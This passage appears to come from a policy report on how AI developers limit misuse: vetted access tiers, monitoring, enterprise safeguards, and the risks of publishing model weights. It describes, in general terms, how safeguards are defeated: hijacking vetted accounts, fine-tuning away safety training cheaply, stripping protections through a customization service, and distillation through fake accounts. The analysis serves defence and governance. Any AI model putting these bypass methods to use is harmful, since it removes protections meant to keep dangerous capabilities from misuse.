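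Attackers can steal or borrow a vetted user's account and then face fewer blocks than an ordinary user. Suppose 200 organizations each give 50 employees access, and attackers take over one account in a thousand each year. They would get 10 accounts a year, or 10,000 if the program grew to 200,000 organizations of the same size. Widening access would make vetting fairer, but it would also lead to more stolen accounts.

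The tiers limit what a thief gains, because a stolen Defense account should not unlock exploit writing. Each tier also has its own security controls, according to Claims Journal. Monitoring can help, since a thief is likely to use the model differently from the account's owner. These measures should work reasonably well against attacks that take many steps. They should work less well against attacks that need only one answer, or against a dishonest employee, whose account and job are both genuine.

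Monitoring reduces users' privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the October program as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer surveillance to get Claude without its filters. Some companies cannot easily accept this, because their requests may contain clients' secrets or details of unfixed flaws.

For businesses, Anthropic has a promising answer in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers and introduced in phases starting in the fall of 2026. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This works well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, which the customer also wants to catch, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable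 5.1 without any data retention, a choice individual users do not get, so it gave up those records before the replacement was ready.

### Once the weights are public

Almost none of these designs work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers, the fallback and the monitoring, and no one has to apply for access. The developer cannot withdraw the copy or fix a weak safeguard in it. Trained refusals remain in the weights, but users can remove them by training the model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

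Safety tests of a published model reveal little about the modified versions that people go on to use. Researchers have also removed protections from a hosted model through the developer's own customization service, but the developer could detect an attacker trying this and shut off access.

The remaining option is to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. Besides filtering the training data, developers have tried making a model "unlearn" specific knowledge after training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to restore the knowledge with a little further training, and that the model may infer it from related facts. A developer could instead train a smaller model on only part of what a larger one can do, such as medical diagnosis without the knowledge needed for weapons. It is unclear how well this would prevent someone from rebuilding the missing ability, and each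 use would need its own model.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access based on risk. Anyone could download models with limited abilities, meant for education. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models under identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the models' abilities grow. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organizations, and nobody could publish their weights. Each model would go into the most restrictive tier required by any one of its abilities, independence, field of use or intended purpose. Toh and Jain want national safety institutes or another independent body, rather than the developer, to assign the tiers.

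This would preserve most of what people value about open models, including private use, cheap customization and independent research, while keeping the most dangerous models on servers where safeguards still work. But it protects people only if every developer near the frontier complies. Toh and Jain propose an international standards body modeled on the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols. Companies follow those protocols because their products would not connect otherwise, but a developer that publishes dangerous weights faces no such penalty.

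Hosting a model does not protect its abilities forever, because competitors can use thousands of fake accounts to collect its answers and train their own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Any model they publish this way will have only the safeguards they choose to add. Anthropic made distillation harder with Fable 5.1 by blocking one common technique for extracting the model's reasoning, at first only for new API accounts.

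A developer that still wants to publish a model's weights can at least test first whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Toh and Jain would make this test part of deciding a model's tier. If the safeguards fail, the developer can still keep the weights private. Safeguards that pass have withstood only the methods the testers tried, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep trying new ones.
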